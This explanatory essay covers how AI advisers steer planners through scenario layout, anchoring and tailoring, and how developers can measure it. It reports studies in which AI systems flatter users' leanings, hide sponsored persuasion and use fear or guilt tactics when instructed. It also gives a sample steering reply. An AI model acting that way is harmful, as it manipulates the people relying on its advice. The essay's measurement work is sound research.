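Arguments tailored to the user can also change decisions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI gave the same recommendation and evidence throughout but fitted its arguments to some users' circumstances. Tailoring raised the share of people who reconsidered their decision from 35.0% to 59.2%, with no detectable change in how they rated the AI's quality, correctness or trustworthiness. Tailoring isn't always steering, since a user's circumstances can be relevant. But designers can't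 use satisfaction scores to tell whether an adviser is changing decisions, because ratings didn't change in this experiment, and Maier and colleagues' highly rated chatbots had no effect on donations.

None of these experiments changed the other options in a chatbot's reply to test whether people choose an option more often when it is in the middle. For now, the argument that this happens with chatbots is based on the experiments with shoppers, diners and legal decisions.

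### A procedure for presenting futures

An adviser should describe what could happen to the town before listing anything the utility could build, because the utility can't choose its future. This reason is logical rather than experimental. If the adviser offers only "low, medium and high", the planner may match one plan to each future and overlook a plan that would work in several.

Before showing any figures, the adviser should ask for the planner's own low, high and best estimates. This helps record how the advice influenced the planner, but the evidence that it reduces anchoring is weak. Wang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether it does, because all the participants rated each product before they saw a summary. The experiment does offer some support for showing planners the underlying data before the adviser's interpretation.

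Asking first also has a drawback if the model sees the answer. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest or what the stock market would do. Participants said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. On average, the AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it.

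Even so, the discussion brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made answers more accurate on tasks that had a correct one. When the researchers told the AI to be more agreeable, people's choices converged less. A slant towards the user's view seems to reduce the benefit of the advice without reversing it. Software can avoid this slant by storing the planner's estimates and keeping them out of the prompt until the model has produced its own. That would also stop the planner's figures from anchoring the model's estimates.

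The number of scenarios should depend on which uncertainties could change the decision. The utility doesn't know whether household use per head will fall by 2% a year, fall by 1% or stay flat, or whether a large industrial customer will arrive. Together these uncertainties produce six futures, but the adviser can explain them as two questions instead of describing each future separately. It can also merge two futures if the same plan is best in both. No experiment supports a particular number of scenarios, so this step rests on reasoning.

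The adviser should also say how it chose which futures to present. There is fairly good evidence that people draw inferences from a list, but weaker evidence that an explanation corrects those inferences. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, a label had little effect, although the chatbot was still promoting the books.

The adviser then needs to give weights for each uncertainty or state clearly that it isn't giving any. Readers often infer probabilities when none are given, so silence doesn't keep the adviser neutral. It is much less certain whether the words "no probability intended" prevent this.

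Next, the adviser should test every action against every future. Suppose the utility has three plans. Leak repairs and efficient fittings would let it meet demand of 105 million litres a day. A modest treatment works would raise that to 120, and the plan includes land to extend the works and reach 160. A full-sized works would reach 160 at once. The costs are invented. As before, each million litres a day costs one unit if it is idle capacity and three if it is unmet demand. Keeping the land costs three units, and building the extension later costs 20 more than including that capacity from the start. The utility could finish an extension before a factory opened, but it could not finish a whole new works in that time.

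| Future | Demand (million litres a day) | Cost of leak repairs and fittings | Cost of modest works with land | Cost of full-sized works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new industry, use falls 2% a year | 90 | 15 | 33 | 70 |
| No new industry, use falls 1% a year | 105 | 0 | 18 | 55 |
| No new industry, use stays flat | 120 | 45 | 3 | 40 |
| New industry, use falls 2% a year | 130 | 75 | 23 | 30 |
| New industry, use falls 1% a year | 145 | 120 | 23 | 15 |
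| New industry, use stays flat | 160 | 165 | 23 | 0 |

Suppose meter readings suggest that use has a one in six chance of falling by 2%, a one in two chance of falling by 1% and a one in three chance of staying flat, whether or not industry arrives. Without new industry, the average costs are 17.5 units for leak repairs and fittings, 15.5 for the modest works and 52.5 for the full-sized works. With new industry, they are 127.5, 23 and 12.5, in the same order. The modest works is therefore the cheapest on average unless new industry is more than about 78% likely, so the adviser can recommend it without knowing whether that probability is 10% or 50%.

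Keeping the land is a separate decision. Without the land, the modest works would cost an average of 12.5 units if no industry came and 82.5 if it did, so keeping it is worth the cost once new industry is more than about 5% likely. The arithmetic is certain, but the result depends on how accurate the adviser's costs and probabilities are.

The adviser should state any recommendation openly and give its reasons, because a planner can dispute a stated reason but may not notice being steered by the layout. Openness doesn't necessarily make advice less influential. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, chatbots told to hide their persuasion sold fewer sponsored books than chatbots without that instruction. But readers also found the hidden persuasion harder to detect, and a planner can't check an argument if they don't know the adviser is making it.

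### Two replies to the water utility

The planner asks what growth in demand to plan for by 2040. An adviser with the steering three-part layout might reply:

> There are three realistic paths for demand by 2040.
>
> - Conservative (−10%): households keep cutting their use. This path is cheap but risky.
> - Moderate (+5%): a steady, balanced path that most utilities would be comfortable with.
> - Aggressive (+20%): use per head stays flat. This path is safe but expensive.
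>
> You can weigh these against your capital budget. I'll start drafting a plan for the moderate case unless you'd prefer another.

An adviser following the procedure would first show the planner the meter readings and store the planner's own estimates. It might then reply:

> I recommend building a works that raises supply to 120 million litres a day and keeping the land beside it for an extension. Household use and the arrival of a large industrial customer could each change what you should build. Your meter readings show use per head falling by about 1% a year, which would put demand at about 105 in 2040 without new industry. The chance of that is about one in two. Demand would be 120 if use stayed flat (one in three) or 90 if it fell faster (one in six). A large industrial customer would add about 40 to any of those figures. I haven't given that a probability because I have no evidence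 on how likely it is, but that doesn't mean it's unlikely. I compared three plans in all six combinations. Leak repairs and efficient fittings are cheapest if use keeps falling and no industry comes, but they would leave you badly short if industry does come. A full-sized works would stand partly idle without industry. The extendable works costs less on average than either across a wide range of assumptions. This assumes that a shortage costs you three times as much as idle capacity, and that you could finish an extension before a factory opened. If new industry is more than about 80% likely, I recommend building the full-sized works now. If it's less than about 5% likely, you don't need the land.

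The first reply mixes futures with actions. "Households keep cutting their use" describes something that may happen, while "cheap, but risky" describes a plan to build for it. The planner therefore sees only one plan per future and never learns about the extendable works. The second reply separates futures from actions, so the adviser can recommend a plan that suits several futures.

The wording of the first reply also favours the moderate case. It gives a drawback for each outer case but only praises the moderate one, including with an unsupported statement about what most utilities would accept. Its final sentence makes the moderate case the default. The second reply gives a source for its household forecast and does not name the futures after attitudes.

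The first reply leaves out new industry, so the planner can't prepare for it. The second reply includes it without assuming that it would arrive only if household use stayed flat. It also explains why it covers these two uncertainties and says which one has no probability.

The second reply gives the most likely demand without new industry (105) separately from the recommended capacity (120), so a planner who disagrees can see whether the disagreement is about the forecast or the cost of a shortage. For instance, if a shortage cost no more than idle capacity, leak repairs and fittings would be cheaper on average than the extendable works unless the chance of new industry was above about 29%. The first reply doesn't state an assumption like this for the planner to question.

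Both replies favour a middle case, but only the first relies on its being in the middle, because a case can be called "balanced" only by comparison with the cases on either side.

### Objections, and when to give one figure

An adviser that hides a well-supported forecast because it is in the middle also misleads the planner. The meter readings support 105 as the most likely demand without new industry, and deliberately leaving that figure out could be a lie of omission under OpenAI's rules.

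Advisers can also overcorrect. A developer who penalised a model for recommending middle options might end up with one that recommends the full-sized works, which cost 37 units more on average than the modest works if no industry comes. Adding dramatic futures to avoid a set of three can also make planners overestimate how likely those futures are. If partition dependence is as strong as in the earlier illustration (k = 0.3), a planner who would otherwise give a fourth scenario a 2% chance would judge it about 9% likely.

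Length is a more practical objection. The second reply is about four times as long as the first, and a busy planner may not finish it. According to its release notes, OpenAI changed one of its ChatGPT models in May 2026 to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. For complicated advice, the company's rulebook suggests putting the key points first and offering the details on request. This partly solves the problem, and it is why the second reply opens with the recommendation. But an opening recommendation may influence how the planner reads the rest, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest. The risk seems worth taking when the planner has already seen the data, because someone who reads only the first sentence should still get the adviser's recommendation.

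Many users want one answer, and the procedure allows for that, but the right figure depends on its use. A planner filling in a capacity spreadsheet needs 120, while a colleague forecasting income from water bills, assuming no new industry, would do better with 105. An adviser that doesn't know how the figure will be used should ask, or give both and briefly explain what each is for.

A plain best estimate is more useful than scenarios when no plausible future would change what the user does, when the user can easily correct a mistake, or when past data contain nearly everything worth knowing. For example, the students forecasting demand for phones and tablets did better with the charts alone. If the planner asks how much water the town will use next Tuesday, and the reservoir can cover any likely error, the adviser should say only "about 100 million litres".

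## How to measure steering in an adviser's answers

The chatbot experiments did not test whether people favour the middle option in an adviser's answer. A developer can test this with the adviser's own users by giving two groups the same facts but different lists of options.

### Holding the information constant

Suppose every participant receives the same background sheet about the water utility. It lists the four scenarios with the same probabilities as before (15%, 45%, 30% and 10%, from lowest growth to highest) and includes the fact that a shortage costs three times as much as idle capacity. The adviser's answer then illustrates three of the four scenarios. A computer randomly gives half the participants an answer about set L (−10%, +5% and +20%) and the other half an answer about set H (+5%, +20% and +60%). The two answers match in layout, length and tone, and neither recommends anything.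 Each participant then chooses one of the four plans.

Without the sheet, the experiment would count good reasoning as steering. A planner might think there is a 20% chance that demand will grow by 20% or more. At these costs, building for +5% is cheapest while that chance is below 25%. The planner reads set H, reasonably infers that the adviser had grounds for mentioning +60%, and raises that estimate to 30%. Building for +20% is now cheapest, so the planner switches. Another planner might switch only because +20% had moved to the middle, and the two choices would look identical.

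The study design has to separate these two planners, because better statistics can't do so afterwards. *Extending Compromise Effect Models*, which proposes several models for predicting such choices, notes that the models can capture the compromise effect whatever mechanism produces it. If inference accounted for two-thirds of the effect, as Zettelmeyer and colleagues found for their products, a gap of 18 percentage points measured without controlling for inference would include only 6 points of steering.

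Even with the sheet, participants may assume that the adviser had a reason for illustrating those three points. The answer should therefore include the true statement that a computer picked the set at random. Omitting that statement for two more groups would show how much of the gap comes from this assumption.

The controlled experiment measures only the part of the effect that nobody can defend as reasonable. Ordinary users seldom receive a full set of probabilities, so the effect is probably larger in everyday use than in the experiment.

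### The middle shift

One number can summarise the result:

middle shift = ½ × {[P(+5 | L) − P(+5 | H)] + [P(+20 | H) − P(+20 | L)]}

P(+5 | L) is the share of people who choose the +5% plan after reading set L. The first bracketed term is the +5% plan's gain in share from being in the middle instead of at the low end, and the second is the +20% plan's gain in share from being in the middle instead of at the high end. These shares are invented.

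| Plan chosen | After reading set L | After reading set H |
|---|---|---|
| +5% | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| +20% | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| −10% or +60% | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The middle shift is ½ × (0.18 + 0.18), or 0.18, so a plan gains 18 percentage points on average by being in the middle. The shift would be zero if the list made no difference and negative if people avoided the middle.

Participants must be able to choose any of the four plans, including the one their answer left out. Suppose 10% of people want the −10% plan and 8% want the +60% plan, whichever answer they read. If the experiment allowed only the three illustrated plans, people who wanted −10% would have to choose +5% after reading set H, and people who wanted +60% would have to choose +20% after reading set L. The +5% plan's share after set H would rise from 30% to 40%, and the +20% plan's share after set L would rise from 34% to 42%. Each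 plan would seem to gain less from being in the middle, and the measured shift would fall from 18 points to 9.

A positive middle shift could come from anchoring rather than position, because the sets also contain different numbers. The growth figures average 5% in set L and about 28% in set H, so if people drift towards the average of the figures they read, that alone could pull one group down and the other up. A third group could read +5%, +20% and +25%, which keeps +20% in the middle but lowers the average to about 17%, half as far above set L's average as set H's is. The middle shift between this group and the set L group should be about as large as before if position is the cause, but roughly half as large if anchoring is.

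### How many people the experiment needs

To compare one plan's share between two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the plan's typical share and d is the difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists. For a 10-point difference in a share near 40%,

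n = 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 7.84 / 0.01 ≈ 376

The experiment therefore needs about 376 people per group, or 752 for sets L and H. Detecting a difference half as large, 5 points, takes four times as many people, or about 1,505 per group. With 100 per group, the smallest difference the experiment could detect as reliably is about 19 points, which is larger than the average gain Simonson found among students choosing products.

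Detecting the middle shift takes slightly fewer people because it uses both plans. Each participant scores ½ for choosing +5%, −½ for choosing +20% and 0 for anything else. The middle shift is then the average score after set L minus the average score after set H. If each plan's share is about 40%, detecting a 10-point shift takes about 314 people per group. With 376 per group and the invented shares above, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12 to 24 points.

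Large groups don't help if participants skim. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 501 Americans to choose between printers, televisions or phone plans, sometimes from a pair and sometimes from a list of three designed to produce a compromise effect. They found no significant effect overall, though it did appear among people who took clearly longer than average to answer, in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. They also compared options' shares of everyone's choices with and without a third option, and this comparison of absolute shares tends to give the weakest results. Comparing L with H avoids that problem, but hurried participants could still hide an effect that deliberate planners would show.

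A positive control, a change that ought to alter people's answers, can reveal whether participants are paying attention. Jhang used one when testing language models for a preference for the status quo. Randomly assigned labels moved several models' judgements only slightly, but advice from someone who had studied the person's circumstances moved every model's by more than five points, which showed that the models could respond. In the water experiment, an extra group could receive a sheet that presents +60% as the most likely outcome. If that group chose the same plans as everyone else, a middle shift of zero would be weak evidence against steering, because participants may not have been paying attention.

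### Beliefs, plans and a group without advice

The experiment should ask separately which scenario is most likely and which plan the utility should choose. By the sheet's figures, +5% is the most likely scenario but +20% is the best plan. A pull towards the middle option would therefore improve forecasts and worsen plans in set L, and do the reverse in set H. A single score for "good answers" could hide these effects by averaging them out.

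Each question has its own middle shift. If the shift is 0.18 for plans and close to zero for beliefs, people are choosing the middle plan without thinking its scenario is more likely, perhaps because it is easy to defend. Giving them better probabilities won't help much. If both shifts are large, the list has changed people's forecasts, and their choice of plan may follow from those. Someone who has just named +5% as most likely may feel obliged to plan for it, so half the participants should answer the question about plans first.

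*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that beliefs and actions can change separately. The 10,101 participants were in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to promote one side of a question about public policy, investment or health supplements. The others read cards that also favored one side. The researchers recorded people's views before and after, then offered them the chance to take actions that appeared to have real consequences.

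| Subject | Did views differ between the groups? | Actions that differed | Actions that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Signing a petition | Donating part of a bonus |
| Investment | Yes | Staking bonus money on the chosen strategy | Asking to see a financial adviser |
| Health supplements | Yes | None | Paying for a trial, asking to see a health adviser |

"Differed" here means differed by a statistically significant amount. A developer who measured only views would have expected behaviour to change in all three subjects.

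The study's cards were slanted too, so it measured only what a conversation adds to slanted reading, not the chatbot's whole influence. The water experiment should therefore include a third group that reads the background sheet but no answer. If 40% of that group chose the +5% plan, set L would have raised the plan's share by 8 points and set H would have lowered it by 10. The middle shift alone can't show how far each set moved people from what they would have concluded on their own.

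A no-advice group also reveals effects that every version of the answer shares. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. Sets L and H might reduce this willingness equally, so comparing only those two could miss the effect. Measuring it requires letting participants answer "I don't know."

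Results also depend on where the experiment takes place. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries showed significantly different outcomes. A shift toward the middle option measured in Ohio may therefore be a poor predictor of how ministers in Abu Dhabi would choose.

### Testing the pull of a number

Measuring anchoring requires a separate experiment in which only the first figure varies. Participants read a short description of the town, then a figure for 2040 of either 100 or 140 million litres a day, and then give their own estimate. Half learn that a computer picked the figure at random, and the rest learn that it came from a forecast based on meter readings. To avoid lying to the second half, the developer can take 100 and 140 from two real forecasts of similar quality and choose at random which one each person sees.

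Suppose the average estimates are 117 and 121 after the random figures, and 110 and 130 after the forecasts. The anchoring index for the random figures is 4/40, or 0.10, all of which is bias. The index for the forecasts is 20/40, or 0.50, which is right if a forecast of that quality deserves half the weight.

Measuring both indices shows whether a remedy also weakens people's response to good advice. If a general warning cut the first index to 0.05 and the second from 0.50 to 0.25, it would look successful in an experiment that used only random figures, even though it had halved people's response to sound evidence. A note explaining the figure's source would be better if it cut the first index and left the second at 0.50.

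Jhang used the same pairing on language models, presenting identical numbers once as the output of a random number generator and once as coming from a reliable source. The difference between the two indices, called source selectivity, would be 0.40 in the invented example. Jhang also measured the index on a logarithmic scale:

log anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

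On this scale, an estimate 50% too high counts the same as one a third too low. This suits quantities such as water demand, where errors tend to grow with the size of the figure. The invented forecasts again give about 0.50.

High selectivity doesn't guarantee accuracy. Jhang's "reliable" numbers were all wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that could answer correctly without them had good reason to ignore them and would have a selectivity near zero. For the water utility, evaluators need to compare the index for the forecasts with the weight those forecasts deserve.

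### Auditing the answers

Experiments on users are slow, so developers also need to check the adviser's answers directly. In an audit, the developer asks the adviser a set of questions and records how many scenarios each answer contains, their values and order, and which one the adviser favours. A scenario counts as favoured if the adviser recommends planning for it, calls it the most likely, makes it the default or lists only its advantages.

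The spacing between scenarios is easy to record as

position of the middle = (middle − low) / (high − low)

Set L scores 0.5, because +5% is halfway between −10% and +20%. Set H scores 0.27. The Bank of England's three April scenarios score 0.11 for inflation in the second quarter of 2027. If an adviser's answers about water, wages and wheat all score 0.5, the adviser is probably adding the same amount to a central guess as it subtracts, because real risks are rarely that symmetrical.

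Counting how often an adviser favours the middle scenario doesn't show whether it is following the evidence or favouring the middle out of habit. Suppose the evidence points to the middle scenario in 80 of 100 questions. An adviser that always follows the evidence favours the middle 80 times, but so does one that ignores the evidence and favours the middle 80% of the time. On 100 further questions where the best-supported answer is at one end, the first adviser would never favour the middle, while the second would do so about 80 times. The question bank therefore needs plenty of questions with the best-supported answer at one end, split evenly between the low end and the high end.

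For those questions, the auditor has to supply the scenarios along with the evidence. An adviser that writes its own list can always put its best guess in the middle and add a case on either side. Its middle scenario would then be its honest forecast, and the auditor could learn nothing about its judgement from the count. Free answers are still worth auditing to see whether they leave out a future that the evidence makes important, as set L leaves out new industry.

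An auditor who supplies the list also needs to vary its order, which can greatly affect the answers. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) put each multiple-choice question to several models in its original order, in reverse and in six random orders, then checked whether each model still picked the same answer. It did not assume that the original order was the least biased. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked Jev, the commercial decision model, to choose between eliminating one risk entirely and reducing total harm by more. Jev chose the larger reduction 99.6% of the time with the options in one order and 65.6% with them in the other.

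A model's judgement can shift without changing its final choice. In one of Imperatrice and colleagues' tasks, describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains changed Jev's choice in only 3% of responses, but it raised the probability Jev gave the risky option by an average of 34 points. An audit that checked only final choices would miss most of this shift, and a slightly different question could change the adviser's recommendation. Auditors should record probabilities where the model gives them, and repeat identical calls to measure random variation, as in the earlier study of Jev.

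The question bank also needs new questions. Jev answered a famous probability problem correctly in all 500 responses but got an adapted version wrong in all 500. An adviser could therefore get a perfect score on an audit built from textbook examples of bias and still show bias on a real planning question.

Reading thousands of answers by hand is impractical, so auditors may use a second language model to label them. Akbulut and colleagues did this to count manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. They first checked the labelling model against 5,401 human judgements. The checks covered only public policy, so the researchers used the model's labels only for that topic.

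Their results also suggest that an audit of an adviser's answers cannot show how much those answers influence people. Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies on public policy when told to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when given only a goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's views or actions. Similarly, an adviser that favours the middle option twice as often as another may have no more effect on users. An audit can identify answers worth testing, but measuring steering requires an experiment with people.

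### Simulated users

Developers often replace human participants with language models that simulate users, because a thousand simulated users cost little and reply within minutes. *SimulatorArena* (2025) offers some support for this practice. It used 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing, and found that simulated users with detailed profiles rated AI assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. This helps predict which assistant people will prefer, but measuring steering requires knowing how an irrelevant change alters a person's answer.

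Simulated users also behave differently from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start, and seldom pushed back when the assistant made a mistake. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people, and were polite about twice as often. An agreeable simulated planner might accept whatever plan an adviser seems to favour, which would make steering look stronger than it is with people.

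Peng and colleagues tested whether simulated people reproduce the compromise effect. For each of their 501 participants, they built a digital twin, a language model supplied with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The people showed no significant compromise effect overall, while their twins showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. A default increased people's choice of green energy but had no significant effect on the twins. For organ donation, the default had a significant effect on the twins but not on people, and 88% of twins stayed registered as donors when that was the default, compared with 61% of people.

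These twins do a little better at reproducing anchoring. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the data behind them, reports that they reproduced six of ten established results, including anchoring on a question about the height of the tallest redwood. But the twins reversed people's well-known tendency to continue a project because they have already spent money on it. A developer can't tell in advance which effects a simulator will get right.

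General measures of realism can miss such failures. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares how often simulated and real users take each kind of action, such as reporting a bug, with an overlap score:

overlap = 100 × sum of the smaller of the two shares for each action

In the water-plan example, a simulator can score high even if it shows no steering. Suppose 39% of simulated planners choose +5%, 43% choose +20% and 18% choose something else, whichever set they read. The overlap with the invented human shares is 91 out of 100 for both sets. But the simulated middle shift is zero, while the human one is 18 points.

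Simulated users are useful for finding confusing questions and broken software before real participants arrive. But researchers shouldn't use simulated responses to measure the shift toward the middle option, at least until a simulator has reproduced human results on lists that are new to it.

### Logs and product tests

A developer can use records of real conversations to measure how often an adviser gives three scenarios, how often users ask about the middle one next, and whether they request a plan based on it. These records are also the best source of questions for an audit, because they contain planners' own wording.

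Conversation logs are much weaker evidence of influence. Most users may ask for a plan based on the middle scenario because it was the best one, or because the adviser offered to start on it. Users who mention a moderate figure may also receive a list centred on it and then choose the figure they wanted from the start. The logs end when the conversation does, so they rarely record what the council decided to build.

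A randomised product test solves part of this problem. The developer randomly assigns users to different layouts and compares what they do next. Because assignment is random, a difference in behaviour between the groups must come from the layout or from luck. The users are also making real decisions, which a laboratory study cannot fully reproduce.

Randomisation doesn't ensure that both layouts give the same information, though. If one mentions new industry and the other doesn't, users may have good reason to respond differently. Both versions should contain the same facts and differ only in their order, labels or choice of examples. Product tests record clicks and follow-up requests more easily than beliefs, so it is worth asking some users a short question such as "What demand do you now expect?"

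Colleagues complicate the arithmetic. Planners at one utility discuss their work, so they should all see the same layout, and their answers will resemble each other. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of planners at each utility and r is the correlation between colleagues' answers. With ten planners per utility and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and 376 people per group become about 714. Few advisers for water utilities have that many users, so a product test may suit a general chatbot better than a specialised one.

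A developer can ethically test two layouts that both seem good, but shouldn't give a real utility a list it expects to be misleading. Strong forms of steering should be tested only in experiments with invented towns and consenting participants.

### One anchoring experiment run 2,430 ways

Tests on the model itself are cheap enough that a researcher can repeat them until one gives the desired answer. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrated this danger by asking whether language models show anchoring. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. This produced 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment, each of which a researcher could defend.

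The anchoring index ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Vaccaro puts the usual human range at 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring by choosing which versions to publish. Agreement across several models would offer little reassurance, because the researcher could have chosen those models because they agreed.

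Some of this spread is expected. An anchor should have more effect in a direct comparison than when it is mentioned in passing, as it does in people, and less effect when the model can already answer the question correctly. Because these situations really do differ, the range of results doesn't show that anchoring in models is an illusion. Vaccaro takes no position on whether it is. The outlier rule, by contrast, changes only the analysis, so it should have little influence on the conclusion.

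Chance alone can also produce an apparent anchoring effect. If a researcher ran 20 independent tests on a model that showed no anchoring, each test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. In 2,430 such tests, about 120 would look significant.

Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. For an adviser, the plan would include the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and the question bank. It would also define a favoured scenario, the rules for discarding answers and the smallest effect that matters. Jhang decided in advance that a change of less than 0.10 in the anchoring index was too small to matter. The plan also needs to specify how to calculate weight of advice, since the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal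 AI* produced different weights depending on the method.

Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a convenient result. That seems right, and publishing the code doesn't fix the problem, since it lets readers repeat the version that worked without showing them the ones that didn't. The same problem affects simulated users. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that their answers vary with settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

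A harder objection is that one registered version is still only one of thousands. Researchers can answer it by registering a set of versions and a rule for combining their results. An adviser's developer might commit to four phrasings of each question, three orders of the scenarios and two model versions, then report the median, lowest and highest middle shift across all 24 combinations. If the median were 2 points and the highest 18, publishing only the highest would be misleading. The highest would still matter to the developer, because some users will phrase their questions that way.

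Preregistration also depends on honesty, because a developer could run every version privately and register the one that worked. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template are supposed to disclose their pilot tests, which makes this riskier but doesn't prevent it. A stronger safeguard is for an outside group to write new questions after the developer has registered the plan and fixed the model version, so that the developer can't have tuned the adviser to them.
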